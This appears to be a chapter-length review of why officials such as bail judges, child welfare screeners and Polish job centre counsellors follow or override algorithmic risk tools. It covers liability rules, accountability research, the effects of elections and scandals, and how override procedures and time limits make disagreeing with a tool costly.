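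A manager can also take following the tool as a sign that a worker lacks skill. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models workers who combine an algorithm's forecast with their own information. Skilled workers have good enough information to overrule the algorithm sometimes, while unskilled workers would do best to always follow it. Following it therefore makes a worker look unskilled, so unskilled workers overrule it to hide their lack of skill. Whether the pressure to follow or to overrule is stronger in a given office presumably depends on what the supervisor believes about the tool. A supervisor who thinks it outperforms her staff will see overrides as stubbornness, while one who hired staff for their judgment will see constant agreement as a sign that she didn't need them.

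Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, examined whether people who must answer for a result choose advice for the protection it gives. They asked managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to forecast next year's sales of walking aids. Managers received a forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI, which they could adjust. The researchers had deliberately made this forecast bad. If a manager's final forecast missed by more than 10 percent, the company's board would question their competence and demand a written justification of at least 200 characters. In half of the design, managers who left the adviser's forecast unchanged did not have to write a justification, however wrong it was.

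Managers should have adjusted the forecast in every version, since accuracy raised their pay (though by well under a euro). The escape cut the average adjustment from 5.05 to 2.76 percent when the forecast came from the human expert. When it came from the AI, the adjustment went from 5.18 to 5.99 percent, so managers made no apparent use of the same protection. Managers who felt comfortable with the AI treated it more like the human expert. When the escape was available, they adjusted the AI's forecast by 4.48 percent, compared with 6.85 percent among those who felt uneasy with it.

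Aschauer and colleagues suggest that this happens because managers doubt a superior will accept an algorithm as a scapegoat. That explanation does not fit the experiment well, because the rule about written justifications was the same for both advisers and left nothing for a superior to decide. Lower trust does not seem to explain the result either, since managers did not report trusting the AI less. Perhaps they carried over a habit from their own workplaces, where people are used to shifting blame onto experts but not onto software.

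The contrast between the human and AI advisers is also statistically weak (p = 0.059). Only 143 of the 225 managers who took part passed the comprehension questions, leaving 87 in the groups without the escape and 56 in the groups with it. Just 23 of those 56 had a human adviser. If the groups started out about equal in size, the harder instructions led more people to fail in some groups than in others, and those who remained may not be comparable.

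Neither experiment used public officials. The forecasters were private-sector managers and the bonus-setters were laboratory participants. Public supervisors often have little control over pay and influence staff through appraisals, promotions and case assignments instead. They also answer for harm to people outside the organisation, which may make them keener on a defensible record than a manager selling walking aids. The experiments give good reason to suspect that agencies punish overrides, but they don't reliably show how much.

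### Who can be sued

American judges have absolute immunity from damages for judicial acts, even malicious ones. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court protected an Indiana judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing or a lawyer to represent her. Setting bail is also a judicial act, so a bail judge has no liability for damages that a risk score could reduce. Someone harmed by a defendant she released can't win damages from her, but higher courts can reverse her, a conduct commission can discipline her, and in many states voters can remove her.

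Child welfare caseworkers have less protection. They usually have qualified immunity, which means someone who sues them for violating a constitutional right must show that the right was clearly established at the time. Several federal appeals courts also give caseworkers absolute immunity for work that resembles a prosecutor's, such as asking a court to take a child into care.

For a hotline screener, *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) matters more than either kind of immunity. Wisconsin social workers had recorded repeated signs that a father was beating his young son but left the boy at home, and the father then beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution gave the boy no right to the state's protection against his father, even though officials knew of the danger. A score of 20 on a closed report would show that the county had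 reason to worry, but under *DeShaney* that is generally not enough for a constitutional claim. (State law may allow other claims, usually with its own immunities.) Removing a child without good grounds, by contrast, can violate the family's constitutional rights.

Federal liability and public blame therefore push screeners in opposite directions. A family whose child the county took is more likely to bring a case in federal court than a family whose report the county closed, so fear of federal lawsuits would give screeners some reason to close more reports. A screener who investigates to protect herself is probably worried about something other than a federal lawsuit.

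In England, a person who suffers harm normally sues the council, which is liable as an employer for its social workers' negligence. Such claims are hard to establish. In *GN v Poole Borough Council* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that a council did not owe two children a duty of care merely because it had powers to protect them and had investigated their situation. To owe that duty, the council would have had to do something more to take on responsibility for their safety.

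Where a duty does exist, courts ask whether the official met the standard of a reasonably competent professional. Following a widely accepted assessment is some evidence that she did. McLaughlin and Spiess note that doctors who depart from an algorithmic standard may draw more scrutiny than those who follow it. But an official who ignores plain signs of danger because a score is low is not exercising the skill that the standard requires.

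Always accepting a tool's recommendation can leave a decision open to challenge in judicial review, where a court considers whether a public body decided lawfully and can cancel the decision. Under a long-standing rule of English law, an official who has discretion may not apply a policy so rigidly that she never considers the individual. An applicant could argue that a caseworker who always follows the tool has broken this rule. If the court cancels the decision, the agency has to decide again, and the caseworker personally pays nothing.

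### What Loomis allows

The best-known American judgment on risk scores imposes a similar limit. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison and five more under supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a formula the company kept secret, and that the score described people like him rather than him as an individual.

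In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the defendant's sentence but restricted how judges may use risk scores in sentencing. Judges may consider a score, for example when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but it may not be the determining factor. They may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also warn judges about its limits, including the secrecy of the method and doubts about whether it overstates the risk that minority offenders pose.

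A Wisconsin judge therefore cannot defend a sentence by saying that the tool recommended it. In practice this rule is easy to satisfy, because most criminal records contain some other reason for a harsh sentence, and a judge persuaded by the score can state that reason first. The trial judge in Loomis's case later said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. The ruling also doesn't expose judges to any personal penalty. If a judge relies too heavily on a score, the worst likely outcome is that a higher court sends the case back.

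### Fear without liability

No prominent judgment in the United States or England has held an individual official liable for overriding a risk score, or excused one because she followed it. Claims about how tools affect legal liability are therefore mostly predictions from general legal rules. The lack of judgments may mean that the risk of liability is tiny, that agencies settle such cases, or that victims seldom learn a score was used.

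Officials can still defer to a tool for fear of liability when their actual legal risk is very small. A school therapist told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to go against an AI system that flagged a student as possibly suicidal, because of the potential liability. Even if he was wrong about the law, his response to the student would be the same.

The fear is also more reasonable than the list of judgments suggests, because an official can suffer a great deal from a case she eventually wins. After eight-year-old Gabriel Fernandez died from abuse in Los Angeles County in 2013, prosecutors charged two caseworkers and two supervisors with child abuse and falsifying records. An appeals court ordered the charges dismissed in January 2020, nearly four years after prosecutors had filed them. None of the four was convicted, but a screener who hears about the case could reasonably fear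 spending years under prosecution.

### The moral crumple zone

If agreeing with a tool gives an official little protection from blame, she may end up responsible for its mistakes as well as her own. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over what happened. This protects the system and those who built it.

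One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made grave errors, but years of automation had given them little practice at this kind of flying, and they had to take over at the hardest moment. Public accounts that focused on pilot error gave little attention to the design of the overall system of pilots and automation.

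The surveys support only part of the theory. Following the algorithm did not reduce the blame on the judge in the drunk-driving story, as Elish would expect. However, the judge had full control of the decision, so ordinary ideas about responsibility predict the same result, and respondents also blamed the algorithm. The Dutch respondents still blamed the agency too, although they judged agencies with outside developers less harshly, which is closer to what Elish describes. To test Elish's claim, a survey would have to vary how much time and information the official had and measure how much people blamed the official, the agency and the developer. If people blamed the official just as much when she had less control, that would be a moral crumple zone.

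Senior officials can also be blamed, as they were after Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015 to 2019 the government used automated income averaging to demand repayments from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the public service's code of conduct. The scheme had removed most of the human checking that once preceded a debt notice, so there was often no frontline decision-maker to blame.

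Elish's theory may therefore apply best where a person is formally in charge but has little chance to correct the system. Allegheny County's low-risk protocol has some of these features. If a supervisor on a busy day leaves the preselected screen-out in place and the child is later hurt, the record shows a human decision. How fair it would be to blame her depends on what she could have learned in the time she had, which the record doesn't show. The risk of unfair blame is lower for high-risk reports, because an unnecessary screen-in is rarely visible as an error.

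### When the tool writes the case note

Generative AI raises the problem in a new form because it can draft a caseworker's home visit notes or court report, rather than give her a recommendation to follow or override. She takes responsibility for several pages of text when she signs them. Supervisors, judges and later caseworkers will rely on those pages, and they have no easy way to tell which sentences she wrote.

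Some governments have decided in advance who is responsible when officials use these tools. Patrick Gorman, an assistant minister in Australia's federal government, told public servants that they were "personally accountable" for their use of generative AI. HerCanberra's *Who's really in charge?* reports that he called "AI wrote it, not me" the new "the dog ate my homework". Gorman also said that AI was no longer optional. Together, these statements make public servants responsible for the output of a tool they cannot freely decline to use.

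An earlier case in the state of Victoria turned out differently, with the privacy regulator holding the employer responsible rather than the worker. A child protection worker had used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The report presented a doll as a sign that the parents were providing suitable toys, when the concern was that the father had used it for sexual purposes. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, which enforces the state's privacy law, investigated and found in 2024 that her department had left her without adequate rules or controls and had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy and protect the family's information. It ordered the department to block several generative AI tools for child protection staff.

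The erroneous sentence about the doll would look fine to anyone who did not know the case. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in language models tested with a large Canadian child welfare agency, although these models read notes rather than writing them. The models could help to track a family's progress towards the goals in its service plan, but they failed to detect developments that take a social worker's training to recognise, which is where practitioners would have wanted help. If drafting tools have the same weakness, a caseworker has to be most careful when checking the passages that require the most judgment, and this checking takes up time that the tool was supposed to save.

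Making an official personally accountable gives her a stronger reason to check drafts, but that may not be enough. Suppose that 2 percent of drafts contain a serious error, that catching one is worth 10 to her, and that the time and effort of a careful read are a burden of 0.5. The expected benefit of reading carefully is 0.2, so she doesn't do it before signing. If personal accountability doubles the value of catching an error, the benefit rises to 0.4, which is still too low. She would start reading carefully only if the agency also gave her enough time to bring the burden below 0.4. Otherwise she keeps signing without a careful read and takes twice the blame for each error she misses.

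## What elections, publicity and scandals do to reliance on a tool

An elected bail judge has the most to lose from a visible error in the last months before an election, when an opponent can use it in the campaign. If fear of blame makes officials check a tool's advice more carefully, bail decisions should improve in those months. The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* by studying judges in competitive partisan elections, where candidates run under a party label.

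### Bail judges before the vote

Their data cover 38,953 bail hearings before 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019. Seventeen of the judges faced re-election in 2017 and 38 did not. The researchers compared how the two groups' decisions changed, quarter by quarter, around the general election. A rise in crime or a new prosecutor would presumably have affected both groups, so a change among the 17 alone would be evidence of the election's effect. The two groups also heard similar cases. In both, the tool recommended detention for 20 percent of defendants, and close to half faced a felony charge.

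These judges did not normally defer to the tool. According to the online appendix to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, 67 percent of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining went free before trial, while 12 percent of those it recommended releasing stayed in jail. Judges therefore appear to have overridden two-thirds of the harsh recommendations and about an eighth of the lenient ones. (The figures count anyone who never left jail as detained, so some of the apparent overrides of lenient advice may be defendants who could not pay their bail.)

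Just before the election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly after the election. Pretrial misconduct changed little.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by the same economists, found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so following the tool more could have improved decisions. A judge uses a tool better only if misconduct falls with the same number of people in jail, or stays the same with fewer people in jail. The judges on the ballot detained more high-risk defendants, but misconduct hardly changed, so the public gained little from the extra detention. The researchers conclude that this kind of scrutiny will not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

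The misconduct result is weaker evidence than it looks, because high-risk defendants are a small part of the caseload. If the election led judges to detain 10 more of every 100 defendants whom the tool recommends detaining, they would detain only 2 more of every 100 defendants overall. If one of those two would otherwise have missed a hearing or been rearrested, misconduct would fall by 1 percentage point. The 17 judges together heard fewer than 900 cases a quarter, so chance alone would typically move a misconduct rate of 30 percent by about 1.5 points. The study probably rules out a large gain in safety, but not a small one.

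The judges' return to normal after the election is better evidence of their motives. If the campaign had made them look harder at the tool's advice and find it sound, they would have had good reason to keep following it. Instead, they behaved as if disagreeing with the tool had been riskier for them only during those few months.

Some of the change may have been unrelated to the tool. Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman found that judges in Washington State gave about 10 percent longer sentences for serious crimes at the end of their electoral cycle than at the beginning. A judge who becomes harsher before an election will agree more often with any recommendation to detain, even if she has stopped reading the scores. To separate harshness from deference, researchers would need to compare defendants of nearly equal risk on either side of the tool's cut-off, as Albright did in Kentucky.

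### When having to explain yourself helps

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed psychological research on how people's judgments change when they expect to have to justify them. They asked when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. They found that people think most self-critically under fairly demanding conditions, only some of which an election meets.

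| Condition for self-critical thinking | A bail judge before an election |
|---|---|
| She learns that she will have to answer before she forms an opinion | Met, because she knows the date of the vote |
| The audience has a legitimate reason to ask | Met, because voters choose her |
| She does not know what the audience thinks | Not met, because she can guess how voters feel about crimes by released defendants |
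| The audience cares about accuracy | Partly met, because voters rarely hear about needless detentions |
| The audience cares how she decided, more than about a particular result | Rarely met |
| The audience is well informed | Rarely met, because few voters know the facts of a case |

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who can't tell what their audience wants to hear often engage in "preemptive self-criticism", which means looking for objections a critic might raise. A judge who had to explain her bail decisions to a respected colleague, without knowing whether the colleague was strict or lenient, would have to think about the harm of detention as well as the risk of release. If she knew the colleague's views, she could simply adopt them, a shortcut that Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, call the acceptability heuristic.

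Timing matters for a similar reason. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability helps only if people do not feel pressed to justify what they have already said or done. Otherwise they tend to collect arguments for the position they hold. An inquiry into a child's injury comes after the screener has closed the report, so it can't improve that decision, and her natural response is to defend it. It may make her more careful in judging the next report, or only in leaving a file that she could defend.

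Tetlock also described people who move towards an audience's opinion and then revert to their own once the audience has left. The bail judges' behaviour after the vote looks very much like this.

Most of the laboratory research used students, who have no careers at stake. *Do the Right Thing* instead studied account, research and creative staff from advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. It reports that accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise whatever the people they answered to would find acceptable.

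### Students, pilots and an unreliable aid

The classic experiments on whether accountability makes people check a machine come from aviation. Linda Skitka describes the basic set-up in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty undergraduates tracked a target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the other instruments were always right.

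In six of 100 events, the aid failed to report something the instruments showed. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. In six other events, the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted. Students followed its advice in an average of 3.9 of these, and only one student never followed it. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

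Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested accountability as a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again with students and an imperfect aid. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events that the aid failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong recommendations. The results suggest that they watched the instruments more closely.

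Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with similar opportunities for error, and making some of them accountable did not significantly change performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may well be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots also already answer to airlines and regulators and fly in the aircraft themselves, so an experimenter's questions probably added little pressure.

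Frontline staff resemble the pilots in this respect, because they already have supervisors, courts and colleagues to satisfy. But they differ from both groups in which of their mistakes come to light. The experimenters could see every error, whether it came from trusting the aid too much or from failing to notice a problem, so participants could look good only by reading the gauges. A bail judge, by contrast, can protect herself by leaning towards detention.

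### Checking or self-protection

People who answer only for outcomes, and whose mistakes are equally visible in both directions, have a strong reason to be accurate, but they may still use a tool badly. Patil and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen in which people who were accountable for accuracy were less likely to apply a good rule that the experimenters had given them, because they looked for something better. Those who dropped the rule did worse. When only one kind of mistake is visible, as in bail decisions, accountability for outcomes gives the judge a reason to choose the safe option and to cite the tool whenever its recommendation matches.

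Process accountability has a better record in experiments. Patil and colleagues list studies in which it led people to search for information more thoroughly, estimate probabilities better and stop investing in failing projects. But Patil and colleagues doubt that these results apply in organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which procedures their evaluators would approve of, so they had to find reasoning that could withstand any criticism. Real employers usually publish their procedures, so an employee can follow the approved one even when it doesn't suit the case, and later defend her decision by saying that she followed it.

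An algorithmic tool can make this defence very easy. Suppose a hotline supervisor reviews a sample of decisions each week and asks whether each screener followed the recommendation. This is process accountability, but a screener can satisfy it without opening the family's records. If the supervisor instead asks what in the records supports the score and what contradicts it, the screener has to read them. Sometimes questioning agreement as well as disagreement also helps, because the screener then cannot tell in advance which answer is safe.

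The tone of the question may matter too. Patil and colleagues expect people to respond better to a request to "help us to understand why you see things as you do" than to a demand to defend their views, because the request treats them as competent. Researchers have not fully tested the effects of such small changes in wording.

### Dutch civil servants after a scandal

The timing of an election is predictable and voters care mostly about one kind of error, whereas a scandal can arrive without warning and draw attention to the opposite kind. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) contains evidence on this that was obtained partly by accident.

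Three experiments in the Netherlands used the same basic task. Participants imagined sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told some participants that the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from human consultants, and told everyone that it was 95 percent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to trust the score or the written evaluation.

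In the second and third experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one, El Amrani, for others. This tested for what the researchers call selective adherence, a greater readiness to follow advice when it matches a stereotype.

| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | 605 citizens, February 2020 | 904 citizens, March 2020 | 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 |
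|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from human consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher with a Dutch name | not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher with a Moroccan name | not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

(The rows on names leave out participants who were not of Dutch descent.)

Roughly nine in ten participants disregarded the score in every experiment, and none of the three groups followed an algorithm significantly more than a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that people had too little experience of such algorithms to trust them as pilots trust an autopilot. The task may also explain the result, because the written evaluation appeared beside the score, whereas Skitka's students had to keep looking at their gauges to notice a conflict. The Dutch results show that people do not easily ignore contrary evidence in front of them, but an official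 in a hurry may not open the file that contains it.

Citizens were more likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan name, whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because the result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers used because they had predicted the direction in advance (p = 0.042, or 0.083 in a two-sided test).

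Civil servants, by contrast, followed the algorithm less than they followed the consultants, and they were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if her name was Moroccan. They answered the survey between 2 and 22 February 2021, weeks after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government. A third of them named the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm.

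The timing makes the experiment more interesting but harder to interpret. The participants differed from the earlier ones in occupation as well as in the news they had just read, and nobody had given civil servants the same task before the scandal. Civil servants might have been more wary of the score than the public even then. The participants may also have wanted to look fair because their survey panel was linked to the government, although the researchers had promised them anonymity.

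Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think a genuine reaction to the scandal is the most likely explanation. They point out that the 498 civil servants who did not know of any public use of algorithms showed no significant distrust of them. In that group, 6.9 percent followed the algorithm and 8.8 percent followed the consultants, a gap of about 2 points. Judging from the published percentages, the gap among everyone else was roughly 5 points. But only about 90 people in the whole experiment followed the score, so the two gaps could easily differ by chance.

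If the scandal was responsible, fear of blame was probably not the main reason, because nobody could punish an anonymous participant for dismissing an imaginary teacher. The scandal more likely changed what civil servants believed about algorithms, or made them watch for discrimination. Watching for discrimination would explain why they were also more lenient towards the teacher with the Moroccan name when human consultants had produced the score. In a real office, fear of blame would add to these effects. The experiment also can't show whether the effect lasted beyond those three weeks.

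In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a cleaner test, which varies accountability but not news coverage. They repeat the earlier experiment and make a random half of the participants accountable before the decision, expecting this to weaken selective adherence. Their conference abstract reports no results.

### The last mistake in the news

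Judges risk losing votes over defendants they release, while the Dutch scandal was about people whom officials had wrongly accused. So, unsurprisingly, judges moved towards the tool's harsh recommendations and civil servants moved away from a low score. Both groups seem to have steered away from whichever mistake was getting attention. Whether that improves decisions depends on whether they had been making that mistake too often.

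In child welfare, the mistakes that make the news are usually deaths. After the killing of 17-month-old Peter Connelly in London became a national scandal in November 2008, applications by English councils to take children into care rose by more than a third within about a year. Social workers and council lawyers made these decisions, and they were not responding to a risk score. The increase shows how strongly one case can affect decisions in thousands of others. It does not prove that councils overreacted, since they may have been leaving too many children in danger before.

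Some officials probably react to such cases more strongly than others. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* offers suggestive evidence that the judges whose overrides were worst were also more likely to overreact to highly salient events. If the same is true of hotline staff, a publicised death would most distort the decisions of those whose judgment was already weakest.

A death could change many of the decisions at a hotline that uses a tool without changing how often staff agree with the tool. For example, the tool might recommend closing 60 of every 100 reports and investigating 40, both before and after the death. If staff override 10 of the recommendations to close and 16 of the recommendations to investigate before the death, they investigate 34 families. If they override 20 recommendations to close and 6 to investigate afterward, they investigate 54 families. The override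 rate is 26 percent in both periods.

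## How override rules and time limits make disagreement costly

An official has to follow the agency's override procedure every time she disagrees with a tool. The agency can make disagreeing as quick as agreeing, or several times slower, without changing her formal power to decide. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists assumptions people make about human oversight, including that officials have this power and that the override mechanism works.

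### What disagreeing involves

Wagner and colleagues (2025) suggest asking what options a person has when she checks an automated decision, what data she sees, whether she has enough time, and what accountability and liability she carries. For overrides, the answers depend heavily on how the agency designs its screens and forms.

Under Allegheny County's high-risk protocol, the default is to investigate, so a supervisor who does nothing approves an investigation. A neutral screen would preselect neither option and require the supervisor to choose.

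Many procedures require reasons only from officials who disagree with the tool. The work this takes depends on what counts as a reason. A Kentucky judge could say "flight risk" over the phone, whereas other officials have to type an explanation or choose from a list. Choosing from a list takes seconds, but an official whose reason isn't on it has to pick an inaccurate one or give up on the override.

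Some agencies also require a supervisor to approve each override, which takes up a second person's time. The supervisor can reject a caseworker's decision to depart from the tool's recommendation, but nobody reviews the cases where the caseworker follows it. If a caseworker thinks the tool is wrong in ten cases and her supervisor backs her in seven, the tool's recommendation stands in the other three, against the judgment of the person who knows those cases best.

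### A ten-minute form

Suppose a caseworker has 20 cases a day and 15 minutes for each. Skimming a case takes 5 minutes, and reading the full record takes another 10. The tool is wrong in four cases. She can spot one mistake by skimming, but must read the full record to find the other three. She accepts a recommendation with a click. If she can also override it with a click, she has time to read every record and correct all four mistakes.

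The agency then introduces a ten-minute form for overrides. Its effect depends on whether she can move time from one case to another.

| | Override by click | Ten-minute form, flexible time | Ten-minute form, fixed 15-minute appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read a record and override | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Mistakes she can correct, on average | 4 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Override rate | 20% | about 18% | 5% |

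With flexible time, she skims everything, fills in a form for the obvious mistake and has time to read about 16 of the other 19 records in full. On average she finds and corrects 2.5 of the three hidden mistakes. With fixed appointments, she can correct only the obvious mistake, because a skim and a form take exactly 15 minutes. If she reads a record in full and finds a mistake, she has no time left to report it. She could correct the three hidden mistakes by working half an hour of unpaid overtime every day.

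The form also gives her less reason to look for mistakes. If a case passes the skim, the chance that it contains a hidden mistake is 3 in 19, or about 16 percent. Suppose she would give up 70 minutes of her own time to correct one. Without the form, reading the record is worth about 11 minutes to her (16 percent of 70) and takes 10, so she reads it. With the form, a correction is worth only 60 minutes after the paperwork. Reading is then worth about 9.5 minutes, less than the 10 it takes, so she stops. She now corrects only the obvious mistake, even if her time is flexible.

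If agreeing required the same form as disagreeing, both choices would be equally slow, but skimming and filling in the form would take all 15 minutes and leave no time for further reading. Requiring a one-line reason for either choice would also treat them equally, and it would leave her most of the reading time.

### Three profiles in Polish job centres

Poland's job centres worked under tight time limits. From 2014 to 2019, they used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance", which determined what help each person could apply for. Before that, the law gave priority to broad groups, such as the long-term unemployed. Just before the reform, these groups covered about 90 percent of the unemployed, so staff still had to choose whom to prioritise. The labour ministry presented the algorithm as an objective replacement for those choices.

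The Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe a 24-question questionnaire used to profile jobseekers. The software answered eight of the questions from existing records, including age, sex, education and missed appointments. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and picked the closest match from a list of answers. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list so that jobseekers could not game the result.

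Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, and a higher score meant the person would be harder to place in a job. The software combined the points into two measures, distance from the labour market and readiness to enter or return to it, and compared the result with fixed cut-offs to choose a profile.

- Profile I was for the people whom the algorithm rated most employable. They could get help finding vacancies and apply for a subsidy to start a business.
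- Profile II gave access to the widest range of services, including training and subsidised jobs.
- Profile III was for those rated least employable. It shut them out of all the regular programmes, and job centres hardly ever ran the optional ones meant for them.

Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2 percent of people were in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III. For those in profile III, the result was close to a refusal of help. They could not appeal against it, and some did not know they had a profile. One man told the researchers that his counsellor had simply started asking questions.

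Counsellors had very little time to profile each unemployed person. The statute, as Poland's constitutional court (the Trybunał Konstytucyjny) quotes it, required job centres to set a profile immediately after registration. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and at first had to profile existing clients as well as new ones. One understaffed office profiled 60 to 70 people a day, at about 7 minutes each. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, and in 2015, 69 percent of interviews took no more than 4 minutes. Those interviews left at most 15 seconds for each question, including one about obstacles to finding work that had 22 possible answers.

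### How rarely counsellors changed a profile

The algorithm's result was formally only a suggestion. A counsellor could accept it without giving a reason but had to type a justification to change it. Counsellors had changed the profile in 0.58 percent of cases, according to a 2015 ministry letter cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. The share may have been higher in later years, but it stayed below 4 percent.

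The same letter reports that 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. This is compatible with the 0.58 percent rate, at which a counsellor who profiled 234 people would change one or two. So about half of counsellors knew how to override the tool and had been willing to, but they did so very rarely.

In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why counsellors who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to correct it. They concluded that the reluctance depended on context, including national policy and how each office worked. Sztandar-Sztanderska later developed this into a general framework in *How Context Matters* (2025), which identifies four types of factors that shape frontline oversight, relating to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The framework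 is partly a response to earlier research that explained over-reliance mainly by the limits of human thinking, such as automation bias.

The software made overriding a profile feel risky. It recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect the justifications. Counsellors saw a green on-screen warning that they "should remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". The system also recorded the profiles they accepted, but it showed no such warning for those.

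The policy was unclear about what overrides were for. The ministry left the final decision to counsellors while promoting the tool as a way to correct their subjectivity. Its handbook said they could change a profile when a jobseeker's attitude did not seem to match the answers given. This presented overrides mainly as protection against dishonest jobseekers. Counsellors had less guidance on what to do when they thought the algorithm itself had made a mistake.

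AlgorithmWatch's 2019 article *Poland* attributes the low override rate mostly to lack of time, but adds that counsellors feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Many offices treated the computer's result as final, while others treated it as one part of a broader assessment. Since all the offices had the same software and national rules, local management or custom probably explains much of this difference.

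Professionalism could matter because a counsellor who sees the profile as her own judgment has more reason to correct it than one who sees herself as entering data. That sense of judgment is hard to keep up through 60 four-minute interviews a day.

### How much the form explains

Time alone probably does not explain why counsellors changed only 0.58 percent of profiles. If a justification took 3 minutes to type, a counsellor at the office that saw 60 to 70 people a day would have spent about 20 extra minutes a day changing one profile in ten, enough time to interview about three more people. That is a real burden, but it would hardly have stopped her from changing one profile in 50.

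Counsellors also had little reason to override a profile, even to help the jobseeker. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people took part in an active labour market programme, such as training or subsidised work, and the reform brought no extra funding. Moving someone from profile III to profile II let that person apply for help that might not be available. It also gave the counsellor more work, since they might see people in profile II as often as once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year.

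If a counsellor left a wrong profile in place, anyone else was unlikely to notice. Jobseekers had no grounds for complaint if they had not seen the answers or learned their profile, and those wrongly put in profile III got less help. But changing a profile left a record of the change and the counsellor's reasons, so she risked more by correcting a mistake than by leaving it.

The override rate also leaves out some disagreement. In both papers, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors had considerable influence over the result before the software calculated it, because they chose how to ask the questions and which answers to record. A counsellor who had steered the interview towards the profile she thought right had no reason to override the result.

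These explanations all predict few overrides, and the Polish evidence cannot show how much each contributed. Every job centre used the same software, so there was no comparison group of counsellors who could change a profile without typing a reason. The ministry could have found out at little expense by removing the typed justification, or the green warning, in randomly chosen offices for a few months.

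The low override rate did not show that the tool worked well. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44 percent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. A tool can be useless without being wrong, for example if it tells counsellors what they already know. But Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data about jobseekers were unreliable, and that the developers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis.

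Internal ministry documents show that one of those assumptions was a target split, with about 60 percent of people in profile II and 20 percent in each of the others. Developers adjusted the formula on pilot data until it came close to this split. In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 70 percent in profile II and 15 percent in each of the others. A jobseeker near a cut-off could therefore end up in a different profile without any change in skills, health or willingness to work.

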